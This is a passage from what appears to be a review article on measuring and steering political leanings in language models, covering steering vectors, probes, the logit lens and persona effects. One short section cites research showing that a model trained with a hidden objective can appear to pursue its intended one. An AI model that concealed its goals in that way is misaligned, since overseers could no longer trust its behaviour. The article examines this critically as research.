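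The logistic probe's direction was (1, −1). Adding it once gives (3, 2), which the probe also classifies as Republican because the first number is now larger. But this changes the topic too, lowering that number from 3 to 2, so the best direction for detecting party is not always the best one for changing party alone.

To remove a direction instead, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

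x′ = x − (v̂ · x) v̂

Here v̂ is the concept vector rescaled to length 1. For the probe's direction, v̂ = (0.71, −0.71). The Democrat's border tweet has v̂ · x = −0.71, and removing that component gives (2.5, 2.5). The Republican's border tweet becomes (3.5, 3.5). The two numbers within each pair are now equal, so the probe can no longer detect a party. But a later layer that can identify the topic from other words could still distinguish the two tweets, so removing a direction doesn't always remove the information about party.

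### Essays on nine issues

Kim and colleagues used the weights of each probe as the concept vector for its attention head. They set the strength to α times the standard deviation of the head's activations, with α between −30 and 30, and changed the 16 to 96 most predictive heads at every token. The models wrote essays about issues such as abortion or gun control, each starting with "Regarding [issue], I believe that". The researchers generated one essay for each combination of three models, nine issues, six numbers of heads and seven strengths, 1,134 in total.

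GPT-4o rated the slant of each essay on a seven-point scale. When the team changed at least 64 heads, the correlation between the strength of the change (α) and slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Strength accounts for roughly 37% of the variation in slant for Llama 2 and 15% for the other two models. Slant changed most reliably in essays on immigration and abortion, and least reliably in those on free speech and trust in science.

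Ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) also rated 21 of the essays. Their average ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's (intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). All 21 essays came from Llama 2, so this check doesn't cover the two models with weaker results.

Some of the steered essays were inconsistent. With α at 20, Llama 2 wrote that people should be able to marry someone of their choice regardless of gender, then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. The vector seems to have added a conservative position without removing the original one.

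To check that the models weren't repeating memorised opinions, the team asked Llama 2 about a nuclear energy law and a car workers' strike, both from after its training data ended. The correlations were 0.48 and 0.47. Llama 2 supported the nuclear law whether it was steered left or right, but it cited the climate and marginalised communities when steered left and independence from Russia and China when steered right. The correlations are suggestive, but with 21 essays per event, the true values could be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.75.

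The effect of steering Llama 2 depended heavily on which layers were changed. Steering layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.54, while steering layers 22 to 32 gave −0.02. Yet one of the ten heads that best predicted lawmakers' scores is in layer 26. That head's activity may track the scores without influencing what the model writes, although a late change also leaves few layers in which to affect the text.

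Strong steering damages the writing. When α went beyond 30 in either direction, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of the essays coherent. At α = −50, Mistral kept repeating the phrase "or are not able to work".

### Unfinished sentences and invented quotations

Tam changed a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18, by 15% to 30% of the length of its activation vector. The 150 test prompts were mostly unfinished sentences on disputed issues, and Tam describes three effects:

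- **Reversed stances.** "Medicare for All would" led to praise for a "more equitable" system when Tam steered left, and to "a nightmare for taxpayers" when Tam steered right.
- **A different register.** Bernie Sanders represented "the progressive wing of the Democratic Party" in one direction and "the radical left" in the other.
- **Invented quotations.** The model attributed the line about taxpayers to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman. In another completion, Barack Obama called expanding the Supreme Court a "grave threat". Tam could not trace such statements to the people named.

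Tam gives examples of these effects but doesn't count them, and the examples are mixed. Steering the model right on the prompt "Repealing Obamacare would" produced a list of medical associations that oppose repeal. On the Supreme Court, steering left produced arguments against expansion, which is mainly a Democratic idea, and steering right produced an argument that expansion would be constitutional.

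Steering may also have little effect on whether the model invents quotations, and may mainly affect whom it quotes. The model also invented a byline for the legal commentator Jonathan Turley when the partisan direction was removed. The examples include no completions from the unaltered model, which might continue a headline-like prompt as a news story anyway.

The model's answers also differed on some questions without explicit political content. Asked for the best places to move to, it listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Tam saw no effect on questions about cars and home energy, which suggests that the vector doesn't affect every answer equally. But with only one completion in each direction, we can't distinguish the effect of steering from ordinary variation between samples.

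Removing the direction worked for some prompts but not others. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain biographical sentence, but its completion of "Repealing Obamacare would" still mentioned "a public health crisis", and its description of Medicare for All became "a step back for patient care". Tam offers three explanations for the left-leaning cases: the bias may be spread across the model's weights, partisanship may occupy several directions, or later layers may restore what was removed at layer 18.

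There may be a simpler reason. In Tam's follow-up study, ordinary unfinished sentences scored further right on this probe than Republican tweets did. Setting their score to zero would then push them left instead of making them neutral.

### Questionnaire answers in five languages

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B while it answered the PCT. They computed the difference between each attention head's mean activations on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts, citing earlier work in which such differences steered models better than a probe's weights did. They then changed the activations of 256 heads, a quarter of the total. In English, the scores moved in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the prompt.

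The same vectors also shifted the scores in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. This is good evidence that part of the model's left-right distinction is shared between languages, but in some languages many answers became unusable. The table shows the average number out of 62 with α at 25:

| Language | Before steering | Steered towards conservative | Steered towards liberal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
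| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

At α = 30, the Romanian figure for conservative steering rose to 37.1. If missing answers count as zero, they pull the score towards the centre, so a left-leaning model that stops answering would appear to move right. The Slovenian result is the most convincing evidence of transfer because nearly all the answers remained usable.

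### Judging bias, voting and rewriting

*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) applied Kim's method to three models to test whether a vector that changes essays also affects other political tasks. For the first task, GPT-4o mini wrote 240 statements in the names of 40 lawmakers, and the models judged whether each had a liberal or conservative bias.

Llama 2 labelled most statements conservative when Zhang steered it left, and liberal when Zhang steered it right. Zhang compares this to a change in point of view, since a centrist looks conservative from the left. The table gives the correlations between α and the average label. A negative value means that the labels moved in the opposite direction to the steering:

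| Model | 8 heads changed | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

(Zhang's stated coding, with liberal as +2 and conservative as −2, would give the opposite signs. One of the scales is probably reversed, because the label counts for Llama 2 support Zhang's reading.)

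Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite of Llama 2. Zhang suggests that the model doesn't separate its own leaning from a text's, but that doesn't explain why the correlation's sign flips at 32 heads and flips back at 64. Each correlation is also based on only seven averages, one per intervention strength, so a value near −1 shows a steady change in the labels, which could still be small.

Even the Llama 2 result could reflect a change in vocabulary rather than judgment. American conservatives often use "liberal" as a criticism, so pushing a model towards conservative text could make that word more likely.

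For the second task, Zhang asked each model whether it would most likely vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump "as a liberal" or "as a conservative". As a liberal, the models almost always chose Biden, regardless of steering. As a conservative, Llama 3.1 changed its choices roughly as intended and Qwen hardly changed, but Llama 2 chose Biden more often when steered to the right.

In a thesis with the same title, Zhang (2026) discusses several possible reasons. Vote choice may depend on information the vector doesn't capture, or the persona may already push the activations so far that the vector adds little. Training as an assistant may also have made the models favour Biden by default.

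The wording of the question may explain the result for the liberal persona. A committed conservative would also predict that a liberal votes for Biden, so a model that had moved right should give the same answer. The wording can't explain Llama 2's shift in the wrong direction, however.

In the third task, Llama 2 had to rewrite the 240 statements neutrally. Steering it left introduced phrases such as "systemic oppression". Steering it right moved the rewrites to the right, according to GPT-5, but made the published example incoherent. Zhang attributes this asymmetry to the model's training, a plausible but untested explanation.

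In the thesis, Zhang also applied the text-based direction to images. The direction's scores for 550 official portraits of members of Congress correlated at 0.54 with the members' DW-NOMINATE scores. Zhang accepts that the direction probably reflects both ideology and the model's recognition of politicians and their parties.

### Would a random vector or a plain instruction work as well?

None of these four studies compares its vector with random vectors of the same length. If adding any vector disrupts the model, the disruption should affect steering left and steering right in much the same way, so it is unlikely to explain the steady trend from left to right in Kim's essays. The comparison matters more for the odd results, such as Llama 2's conservative persona choosing Biden. If random vectors also produced that choice, it would not be evidence about ideology.

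The studies also don't compare steering with a simple instruction such as "write as a conservative". Work on other subjects suggests that such instructions are hard to beat. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting Llama 3.1 8B. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a stronger steering method that beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion. Prompting still did best on the steering benchmark AxBench, where, according to the study, explicit instructions control the topic better. Either method could work better for steering political opinions, which involve both a general disposition and knowledge of particular people and policies.

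For someone who just wants a conservative essay, the comparison with prompting decides which method to use. It matters less for testing whether a particular direction in the activations affects what the model says, because a prompt changes many activations at once and can't isolate the effect of one direction.

### When steering vectors fail

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examines why steering works for some behaviours and not others. Braun tested Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference between paired activations. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two classes of activations were well separated along the vector.

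Agreement between the differences matters because their average can otherwise describe each pair poorly. For example, the hypothetical differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) average to (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with that average. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same average, but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it. A label as broad as "conservative", which covers taxes, abortion and policing, may well produce an average that fits its pairs this poorly. Hu and colleagues built separate vectors for separate dimensions, which could reduce the problem.

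Steering can also work on average but fail on individual prompts. Braun cites Tan and colleagues (2024), who found that steering had no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Political studies should therefore report how many prompts led to responses that shifted the wrong way. Tam's selected examples can't show this number.

Some information is easy to read from activations but hard to change. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied a model's final output step to its activations at earlier layers and checked whether the correct next token already ranked first. Across 24 simple concepts, the best accuracy on this check predicted how well steering worked, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards a continent raised that answer's probability by 0.77, while steering towards concepts related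 to odd and even numbers typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.01.

Billa also trained a small neural network to recover the next item in sequences such as the days of the week. In Gemma 2 2B, the network was already about 91% accurate at layer 5, but steering had practically no effect at layer 13 and worked at layer 24. Kim found the reverse pattern, with only the early and middle layers affecting the essays. Billa tested single-token answers and no political concepts, so the check may not carry over to longer political texts.

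### What does a successful intervention prove?

Successful steering shows that moving the activations along a vector is enough to change the text, for the model, strength and prompts tested, but the unaltered model may not rely on that direction when it answers.

The steering strength is one reason for caution. In Gurgurov's study, the vector has length 1 and α counts standard deviations of the activations along it, so an α of 25 moves each head by 25 standard deviations. If those activations even roughly follow a bell curve, ordinary text would almost never move them by more than five. Steering this strong therefore puts the model in a state that normal use is unlikely to produce, and researchers may learn little from its behaviour there about how it usually works. A more informative test would move the activations by no more than they differ between real liberal and conservative texts.

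Successful steering also doesn't show that researchers have found a unique political direction. Braun compared seven ways of prompting for training data and found that the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), it is still unclear exactly why steering works.

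Steering shows which political positions a model can be made to express, but it doesn't measure the model's own leaning. The same vector can push a model left or right, much as fine-tuning could turn GPT-3.5 into either LeftWingGPT or RightWingGPT.

Removing a direction comes closer to testing the unaltered model than adding one does. If a model leans left, and the leaning disappears when researchers remove the political direction but not when they remove random ones, then the political direction probably helped to produce it. Kim's models would have been good candidates for this test because all three wrote somewhat liberal essays without steering, but the team only added vectors.

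## Is a leaning found inside the model the model's own opinion?

Many researchers look inside a model because they suspect that its answers hide something. Their argument has three steps:

1. Developers can train a model to sound neutral, so its answers may conceal a leaning.
2. The model's activations carry political information.
3. The activations therefore reveal what the model really holds.

Hu and colleagues object that other methods neglect a model's "internal intentions". They cite Marks and colleagues (2025), who found that a model can appear to pursue its intended objective while having a different one. Marks's team deliberately trained the hidden objective into the model, so the result is good evidence that a model can conceal an objective, but only weak evidence that ordinary models conceal a political leaning.

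The first two steps are sound, since training can make answers much more even-handed and probes separate Democrats from Republicans well. But the third step doesn't follow from them. To summarise a conservative speech against inheritance tax, a model has to represent the speaker's position, whatever answers it would give about the tax itself. A probe might then score the activations as strongly conservative, which would correctly describe the speech.

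*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes three things a feature of the activations may stand for: a concept, such as taxation; a proposition, such as that the rich pay too much tax; or an attitude, such as a goal or a probability. Holding a view requires something like an attitude, but a probe can separate left-wing from right-wing text without detecting any attitude of the model's own. A model can also argue either side without having such an attitude. Debevc and colleagues treat a model's ability to adopt political personas as evidence that it understands the task.

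### Three things a probe score can describe

A conservative score could describe the text the model is reading, the viewpoint it is voicing or the assistant's default stance. Each needs different prompts and labels:

| What the score describes | Prompts | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slant of the text | Statements from both sides on the same topics, with no role for the model | The slant of each statement |
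| Viewpoint being voiced | The same questions, with instructions to answer as different people | The politics of each person |
| Default stance | Neutral questions, with no role and no hint of the user's politics | The assistant's own positions across many wordings and tasks |

The default stance is the hardest to label. Training a probe requires examples with different labels, but a model has at most one default stance on a given tax. Researchers would have to use many issues, including some on which the assistant takes the right-wing side, or several versions of the model whose stances are known to differ.

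Tam's tweet probe best supports the first reading, because its inputs were finished tweets and its labels were the authors' parties. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam also split the activations into simpler features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a few active features. Of the ten features most useful for telling the parties apart, five responded almost exclusively to one party's tweets and resembled talking points. Hu's probes also measure the slant of text. GPT-4o wrote the training statements from an assigned side, and the team added the words "The leaning is" after each one, which prompts the model to classify the preceding text.

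The lawmaker probes fit the second reading better, because in Kim's prompts the model was about to speak as a named politician. However, the probes may have detected only the party that the model associates with the name. Neither the lawmaker labels nor the tweet labels contain information about the assistant's own stance.

Researchers could separate the three readings by giving a model both a role and a text. If the model is told to answer as a conservative and is then given a socialist speech, a probe that measures the slant of the text should score left, and one that measures the voiced viewpoint should score right. A probe that measures the model's default stance should give the same score as it does without the role or the speech.

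### Reading the next word from an earlier layer

Hu's evidence for a gap between internal states and output comes from a technique called the *logit lens*. A model normally converts only its last layer's activation into scores for the possible next tokens. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer:

scores at layer ℓ = W · norm(h_ℓ)

- h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, at the position where the next token will appear.
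- norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output step.
- W is the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary.

The lens therefore shows which token the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing.

Hu and colleagues' published readout of Mistral-7B's candidate answers on taxing the rich covers only layers 25 to 32, the last quarter of the network. Adding a left-leaning vector strengthened "positive" and brought up related left-leaning words. Adding a right-leaning vector favoured "negative" until "subject" replaced it near the output, so the added leaning was still visible in fairly late layers before it disappeared.

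The team first compared this switch to "guardrail behaviour", a term from earlier work in which models tended to avoid guessing sensitive traits such as gender. Under this interpretation, the model has an intention that a trained safeguard overrides. The team dropped the comparison from the published version but still concluded that a model's outputs sometimes don't reflect its internal states.

The earlier layers may instead hold an unfinished computation. In an invented example with only two tokens, "negative" scores 3 after layer 30 and "subject" scores 2, giving probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If the last two layers add 2 to the score for "subject", the probabilities swap. The lens would show the same numbers whether a safeguard had suppressed an answer or the model had worked out what is good or bad about the tax before working out what kind of reply the question calls for.

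*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) supports the second possibility in general. It found that predictions decoded from successive layers tend to converge smoothly on the final output, as they would if each layer refined the previous layer's prediction. It also found the logit lens unreliable. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, for example, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. One possible reason is that earlier layers represent the same features differently from later ones. Hu's switch looks more abrupt, but the first token in a top-five list can change suddenly even when the probabilities change slowly.

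Two details of the experiment are also hard to explain as a general safeguard against political opinions. Without steering, Mistral leaned towards "positive", an answer that such a safeguard should also have blocked, but Hu and colleagues report no override. In Llama3-8B, the word "neutral" became stronger when the vector contradicted the leaning of the input, while a matching vector brought out political words. The late layers may instead produce a neutral word when the signals they receive conflict.

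A better test would disable the parts of the last two layers that make "subject" more likely. If the model then argued coherently against the tax, the safeguard explanation would be more convincing. Researchers should run the same test on non-political matters of taste, because "subjective" is a sensible answer to those too.

### Does assistant training hide a leaning?

The comparison in *The Neutral Mask* avoids the problem of steering. Tam gave the 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after its assistant training. The earlier version, called the base model, completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The assistant called the topic complex and sensitive and began to list arguments.

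Scores on the partisan direction from the tweets ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 for the base model and from −0.01 to 0.39 for the assistant. Tam also identified five features linked to partisan talking points, which were occasionally active in the base model and never in the assistant. When Tam added a feature for attacks on Joe Biden, the base model's output called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the assistant's output still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that the assistant's neutrality masks a partisan structure that training disconnects from the output but does not delete.

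This is good evidence that assistant training changes how partisan information affects the text. It is much weaker evidence of a hidden opinion, because the base model had no consistent opinion. It defended abortion access but wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". It completed sentences about the Heritage Foundation and the ACLU, a civil liberties group, in the voice of each organisation. The training seems to have covered up a range of voices, and the opening words determined which one appeared.

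The narrower range of scores is also hard to interpret. Tam fitted the direction to the assistant's activations and warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan. The assistant also often started a new sentence instead of continuing the one in the prompt, which suggests that it received the prompts as chat messages. If Tam took the activations from the end of the chat format, where the tokens are always the same, that alone could have made the scores more alike.

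Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, offers a different explanation for guarded answers. A model that refuses to argue a conservative position may lack the internal features it needs to do so. Kabir uses the term "ideological depth" to cover both how reliably a model follows political instructions in either direction and how many political features its activations contain.

Kabir compared Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma 2 9B. Depending on which layer was steered, Gemma's probability of a liberal answer ranged from 45% to nearly 100%, while Llama's ranged only from 80% to 96%. Llama often refused when told to answer as a conservative, especially on contentious social topics. On average, a political statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. When Kabir switched off 71 of Gemma's political features, its refusals rose sharply on most topics.

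The feature counts are less convincing than they look, because the figure of 7.3 includes every active feature, political or not, and the two models' autoencoders come from different teams. A stricter selection left 71 features for Gemma and 16 for Llama. Kabir also does not report a comparison in which 71 random features were switched off, which might have caused refusals too.

Judging by other studies, Llama probably does have conservative representations. Tam's steering, for example, made the same model call Medicare for All a nightmare for taxpayers. Kabir's result is still a reason not to assume that every refusal is a safeguard covering a hidden view. But the name "depth" is misleading if it suggests conviction, because a model scores highly when researchers can easily move it in both directions.

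### One sentence can rearrange the representations

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested what happens inside a model when it adopts a political viewpoint. They instructed eight open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, to "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican". They also ran the models with no instruction and with an instruction to respond as a helpful AI assistant.

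For each instruction, the researchers built 33 directions from pairs of opposite words, including good against bad and liberal against conservative, and measured where 9,493 common words fell along them. In Llama 3.1 8B with no instruction, a word's position between liberal and conservative was unrelated to its position between good and bad (correlation 0.02). Under the liberal instruction, words closer to "liberal" also tended to be closer to "good" (0.75), as did words closer to "conservative" under the conservative instruction (0.79).

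The changes went beyond party labels: the conservative instruction, for example, moved "hard" closer to "good" than "soft" was. The differences between the two viewpoints were similar in all eight models, with an average correlation of 0.84. They also resembled the differences between simpler word models trained on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails (0.64). This suggests that the instruction brings out a whole set of associations from partisan text rather than just adding a single political vector.

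The next experiment bears most directly on internal opinions. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes for truth and moral acceptability on uncontroversial examples, such as lying to a supervisor about being sick, with no political instruction. They then applied the unchanged probes to disputed claims and actions.

For actions that conservatives would be expected to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" ranged across probe types from 3% to 21% under the liberal instruction and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one. Accuracy on uncontroversial examples mostly stayed high. A researcher who applied such a probe during a role play could therefore mistake the role's moral judgment for the model's own.

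The condition without an instruction comes closest to measuring the assistant's default stance. In that condition, the probes rated most liberal positions as true or acceptable, and Llama's open-ended answers also tended to favour them. The truth results are a poor measure of political leaning, and the moral results a better one, because the topics included climate change and election fraud, on which the evidence often favours one side.

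But the word directions showed no default preference for "liberal" over "conservative". The two measures may capture different things, since a model could favour liberal positions on particular actions without associating the word "liberal" with "good". Either way, the internal evidence here mostly matches Llama's ordinary answers and doesn't reveal a different underlying opinion.

### Representations that change during a conversation

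A model can also take on a role without an explicit instruction. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 3 27B, using factual questions instead of political ones, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They fitted a direction in the model's activations that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. After a user declared "opposite day" and the conversation included two reversed answers, false answers scored as more factual than true ones.

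The direction might have represented the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one, so the researchers refitted it to track the truth in both ordinary and opposite-day examples. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness. The new direction still worked for basic science questions, but it reversed for questions about the model's consciousness. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking.

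Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model becoming conscious. This suggests that taking part in a conversation matters more than reading about its topic. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role play rather than changes of belief. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma changed somewhat less and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly at all, so studies of small models may overstate how stable representations are.

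The study covers few conversations and no political concepts. Its main measurements come from activations after an answer had appeared, so they can't show that the changed representations caused the model's answers. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a political direction keeps its meaning throughout a long conversation, particularly when the user's stated politics already shift the model's answers.

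### What would count as a stable internal stance?

Researchers would first need to fit a direction to the assistant's own positions on many issues, recorded with questions worded in many ways and without giving the assistant a role. The direction should predict the assistant's positions on issues left out of the fitting, and also the slant of its summaries and essays. Agreeing should be the left-wing answer to about half the questions, because otherwise the direction might only track whether the assistant agrees with a statement.

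If a left-leaning assistant has a stance of its own, the direction should also detect that stance while the assistant argues as a conservative. Researchers could look for such a signal using the approach from the opposite-day refit, which included role-played examples but kept the original labels. They would then need to test the direction in new conversations, because the refit later failed on questions about consciousness.

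Removing the direction should also make ordinary answers less one-sided, while removing random directions should not. This result would connect the representation to the model's behaviour, but it wouldn't show that the method can find a leaning that doesn't show in the answers.

To test whether activations can reveal a concealed leaning, researchers could train one copy of a model to lean left and another to lean right, then train both to give equally neutral answers. People who didn't know which copy was which would try to identify them from their activations. If they succeeded repeatedly, on new topics and with several models, that would be good evidence that activations can reveal such a leaning. Even then, a leaning that researchers deliberately trained into a model might be easier to find than one it picked up from ordinary text.

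## Can economic, social and other political dimensions be told apart?

A method can detect a left-wing leaning without showing whether it concerns taxes, policing or religion. Separability, the ability to isolate one dimension, means something different for each method. A questionnaire separates two dimensions if a respondent who is left-wing on one and right-wing on the other gets a correct score for both. Fine-tuning separates them if training on economic answers changes the economic score but not the social score. A probe separates them if its economic direction predicts only economic positions, even in texts that combine left-wing economics with right-wing social views.

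### What a single axis mixes together

Suppose a nationalist party with left-wing economic policies scores −0.5 on economics and +0.9 on nationalism, where positive means right. Placing the party on a single left-right axis requires weighting the two scores. With equal weights, the party scores +0.2 and looks moderately right-wing. If economics counts for 80%, it scores −0.22 and looks left-wing, and at 20% it scores +0.62. When researchers train a probe on texts labelled only "left" and "right", the mix of subjects in those texts determines the weights.

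Nationalism and social conservatism can likewise occur separately. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) uses a panel of language models to place political actors on 16 axes. The definition of the social axis given to the models includes a warning that a party can be nationalist and hawkish yet permissive about private life.

But separable dimensions can still be correlated. Taller people tend to be heavier, for example, but height and weight are different things. Americans who favour free markets also tend to favour traditional values, and a model trained on American text will probably link the two. If its economic and social directions then point partly the same way, that may accurately reflect how the views go together. A method can separate the two dimensions if it gets the exceptions right, such as the party above.

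### Two scores from one questionnaire

No statement in the Political Compass Test (PCT) counts towards both the economic and the social score, but the two scores are still correlated across models. The average scores that Sakhawat and colleagues publish for 26 models give a correlation of 0.65. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) describes a similar pattern, a diagonal from left-libertarian to right-authoritarian.

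This could mean that economic and social views go together in language models, but it could also result from differences in how consistently the models answer. Nearly all the models lean left and libertarian, and a model that answers partly at random ends up nearer the centre on both axes. Models that differ in consistency would therefore fall along a diagonal even if their economic and social views were unrelated.

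The best evidence that questionnaires can separate the dimensions comes from one model, Grok 4. It scored −0.4 on the PCT's economic axis, closer to the centre than any other model in the sample, but −5.8 on the social axis, more libertarian than most. Excluding it raises the correlation between the axes from 0.65 to 0.84. Grok 4 was also the only one of the 26 models on the market side of the economic scale in both 8values and SapplyValues, so a quirk of one test can't explain its position.

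More axes don't automatically give more information. In the same data, the 8values scores for liberty against authority and for progress against tradition correlate at 0.86. Sakhawat and colleagues argue that the models form clearer groups on the four 8values axes than on the two PCT axes, based on the silhouette score, which compares each model's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. With two groups, the score is 0.422 on the 8values axes and 0.343 on the PCT axes. With three to nine groups, however, the PCT axes score higher in their results.

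Personas could provide a better test, because researchers can specify what each one believes. Bućan and colleagues wrote suitable personas, which take a side on one axis and stay neutral on the other. However, their main measure of movement is the straight-line distance across both axes, which doesn't separate intended from unintended changes. If a persona that took a side only on economics moved a model 30 points on the economic axis and 40 on the social axis, the measure would be 50, even though most of the change was unintended.

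### Does training on one dimension move the others?

*PoliTune*, which trained models on partisan social media posts and then on pairs of opposing answers, also used the PCT's two scores. Its results show that slanted data can shift both scores, but they can't show whether economic training alone would have shifted only the economic one, because the left-leaning and right-leaning datasets each covered many subjects. Testing that would require data that leans right on economic questions and left on social ones, such as answers that favour both free markets and open borders.

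The experiments with narrower data suggest strong links between dimensions. GPT-4.1 shifted on criminal justice and the environment after training on 200 answers about economics. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also trained models on musical taste, using answers to 100 questions that favored either country music or pop, indie and hip-hop. The answers mentioned no parties, politicians or policies. The model trained to prefer country music scored 0.65 on the study's 0-to-1 scale of right-wing extremism, more than twice the score of the model trained on right-leaning economics. As with the economics models, weakened safety training may explain some of this.

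These results show that fine-tuning on one-sided examples doesn't separate the dimensions by default, though separating them may still be possible. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) used more varied training data to get models to represent several ideologies. In the fine-tuned versions of Phi-2 and Mistral, these ideologies had clearer positions on both the economic and the social axis, although closely related ones remained hard to distinguish.

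### Four dimensions inside eight models

Hu and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find separate political directions in a model's activations. They assigned each of 17 news topics to one of the four axes of 8values and collected 970 headlines on these topics from AllSides, a website that compares news coverage across the political spectrum. They had GPT-4o respond to each headline from both sides, using keywords such as "flat tax" or "border control" to define what each side believes.

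For a headline about soaring stock prices and gloomy consumers, the left-leaning statement calls for stronger government intervention and the right-leaning one for lower taxes. The team ran the full dataset of about 10,000 statements through eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They extracted a direction for each dimension at each layer, using the difference of class means, the first principal component and a logistic probe.

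The logistic probe was the most accurate at telling left from right in held-out statements. The table gives its accuracy at the best layer, from the worst to the best of the eight models:

| Dimension | Left and right poles | Topics | Probe accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic | Equality, market | Economy and jobs, taxes, banking and finance | 94.6% to 98.7% |
| Diplomatic | Globe, nation | World, immigration, foreign policy, politics | 96.3% to 99.1% |
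| Civil | Liberty, authority | Civil rights, voting rights, guns, abortion, free speech | 85.1% to 92.3% |
| Societal | Progress, tradition | Technology, religion, education, culture, LGBTQ issues | 91.0% to 96.5% |

Averaged over the four dimensions, the difference of means reached 64% to 92%, depending on the model. The principal component reached only 50%, the level of guessing, to 84%, and it was below 55% in four of the eight models. The civil dimension was the hardest for the probe in every model, possibly because some of its topics, such as guns, fit the two poles badly.

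One general left-right direction could do well on all four dimensions, so high accuracy within each dimension doesn't show that they are separate. Hu and colleagues found that a probe trained on the statements from all four dimensions together also did reasonably well on the held-out statements. Their case for separate directions therefore depends on two other results.

### From 0.85 to −0.17

The first result compares the directions themselves, using *cosine similarity*:

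cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The formula gives 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it gives 0.

Hu and colleagues report that in Llama3-8B, the vectors for economic equality, which they label left, and civil authority, which they label right, have a similarity of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. They conclude that the early layers mix left-wing and right-wing concepts and that the later layers separate them. The paper's text may name the wrong pair of vectors, because the caption of the published chart lists liberty, progress, authority and tradition but not equality.

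Shared vocabulary could explain much of the high figure. "Regulation" is on the keyword lists for both economic equality and civil authority, and "planned economy" on one list is close in meaning to "centralization" on the other. Early layers depend more on individual words, so they would represent statements built from these lists similarly. Both vectors also came from the principal component method. At a layer where this method barely distinguishes left from right, its main direction may capture something else that both sets of statements share, such as their length or tone.

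Some overlap may also be correct, because arguments for the free market and for civil liberty are connected. People often defend markets by appealing to freedom, and GPT-4o did the same in the statement about stock prices, which recommends policies that "promote economic freedom". The team gives the closeness of these two kinds of statements at layer 20 as an example of confusion, but it may reflect this connection.

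The low cosine similarity is easier to get than it looks. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama3-8B's activations, typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero. Errors in estimating the vectors also lower the similarity. For example, if the true direction is (1, 0, 0) but two datasets give estimates of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), the estimates have a similarity of only 0.5.

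A comparison between vectors fitted on different topics within the same dimension is missing. For example, researchers could fit one economic vector on taxes and another on banking, then calculate their similarity. If it were 0.8, a similarity near zero between economics and civil liberty would be good evidence of separate dimensions, but if the two economic vectors also had a similarity near zero, the method would be separating topics. Hu and colleagues do compare the left-leaning and right-leaning vectors within each dimension, but they normally define one as the opposite of the other, so their similarity is automatically −1.

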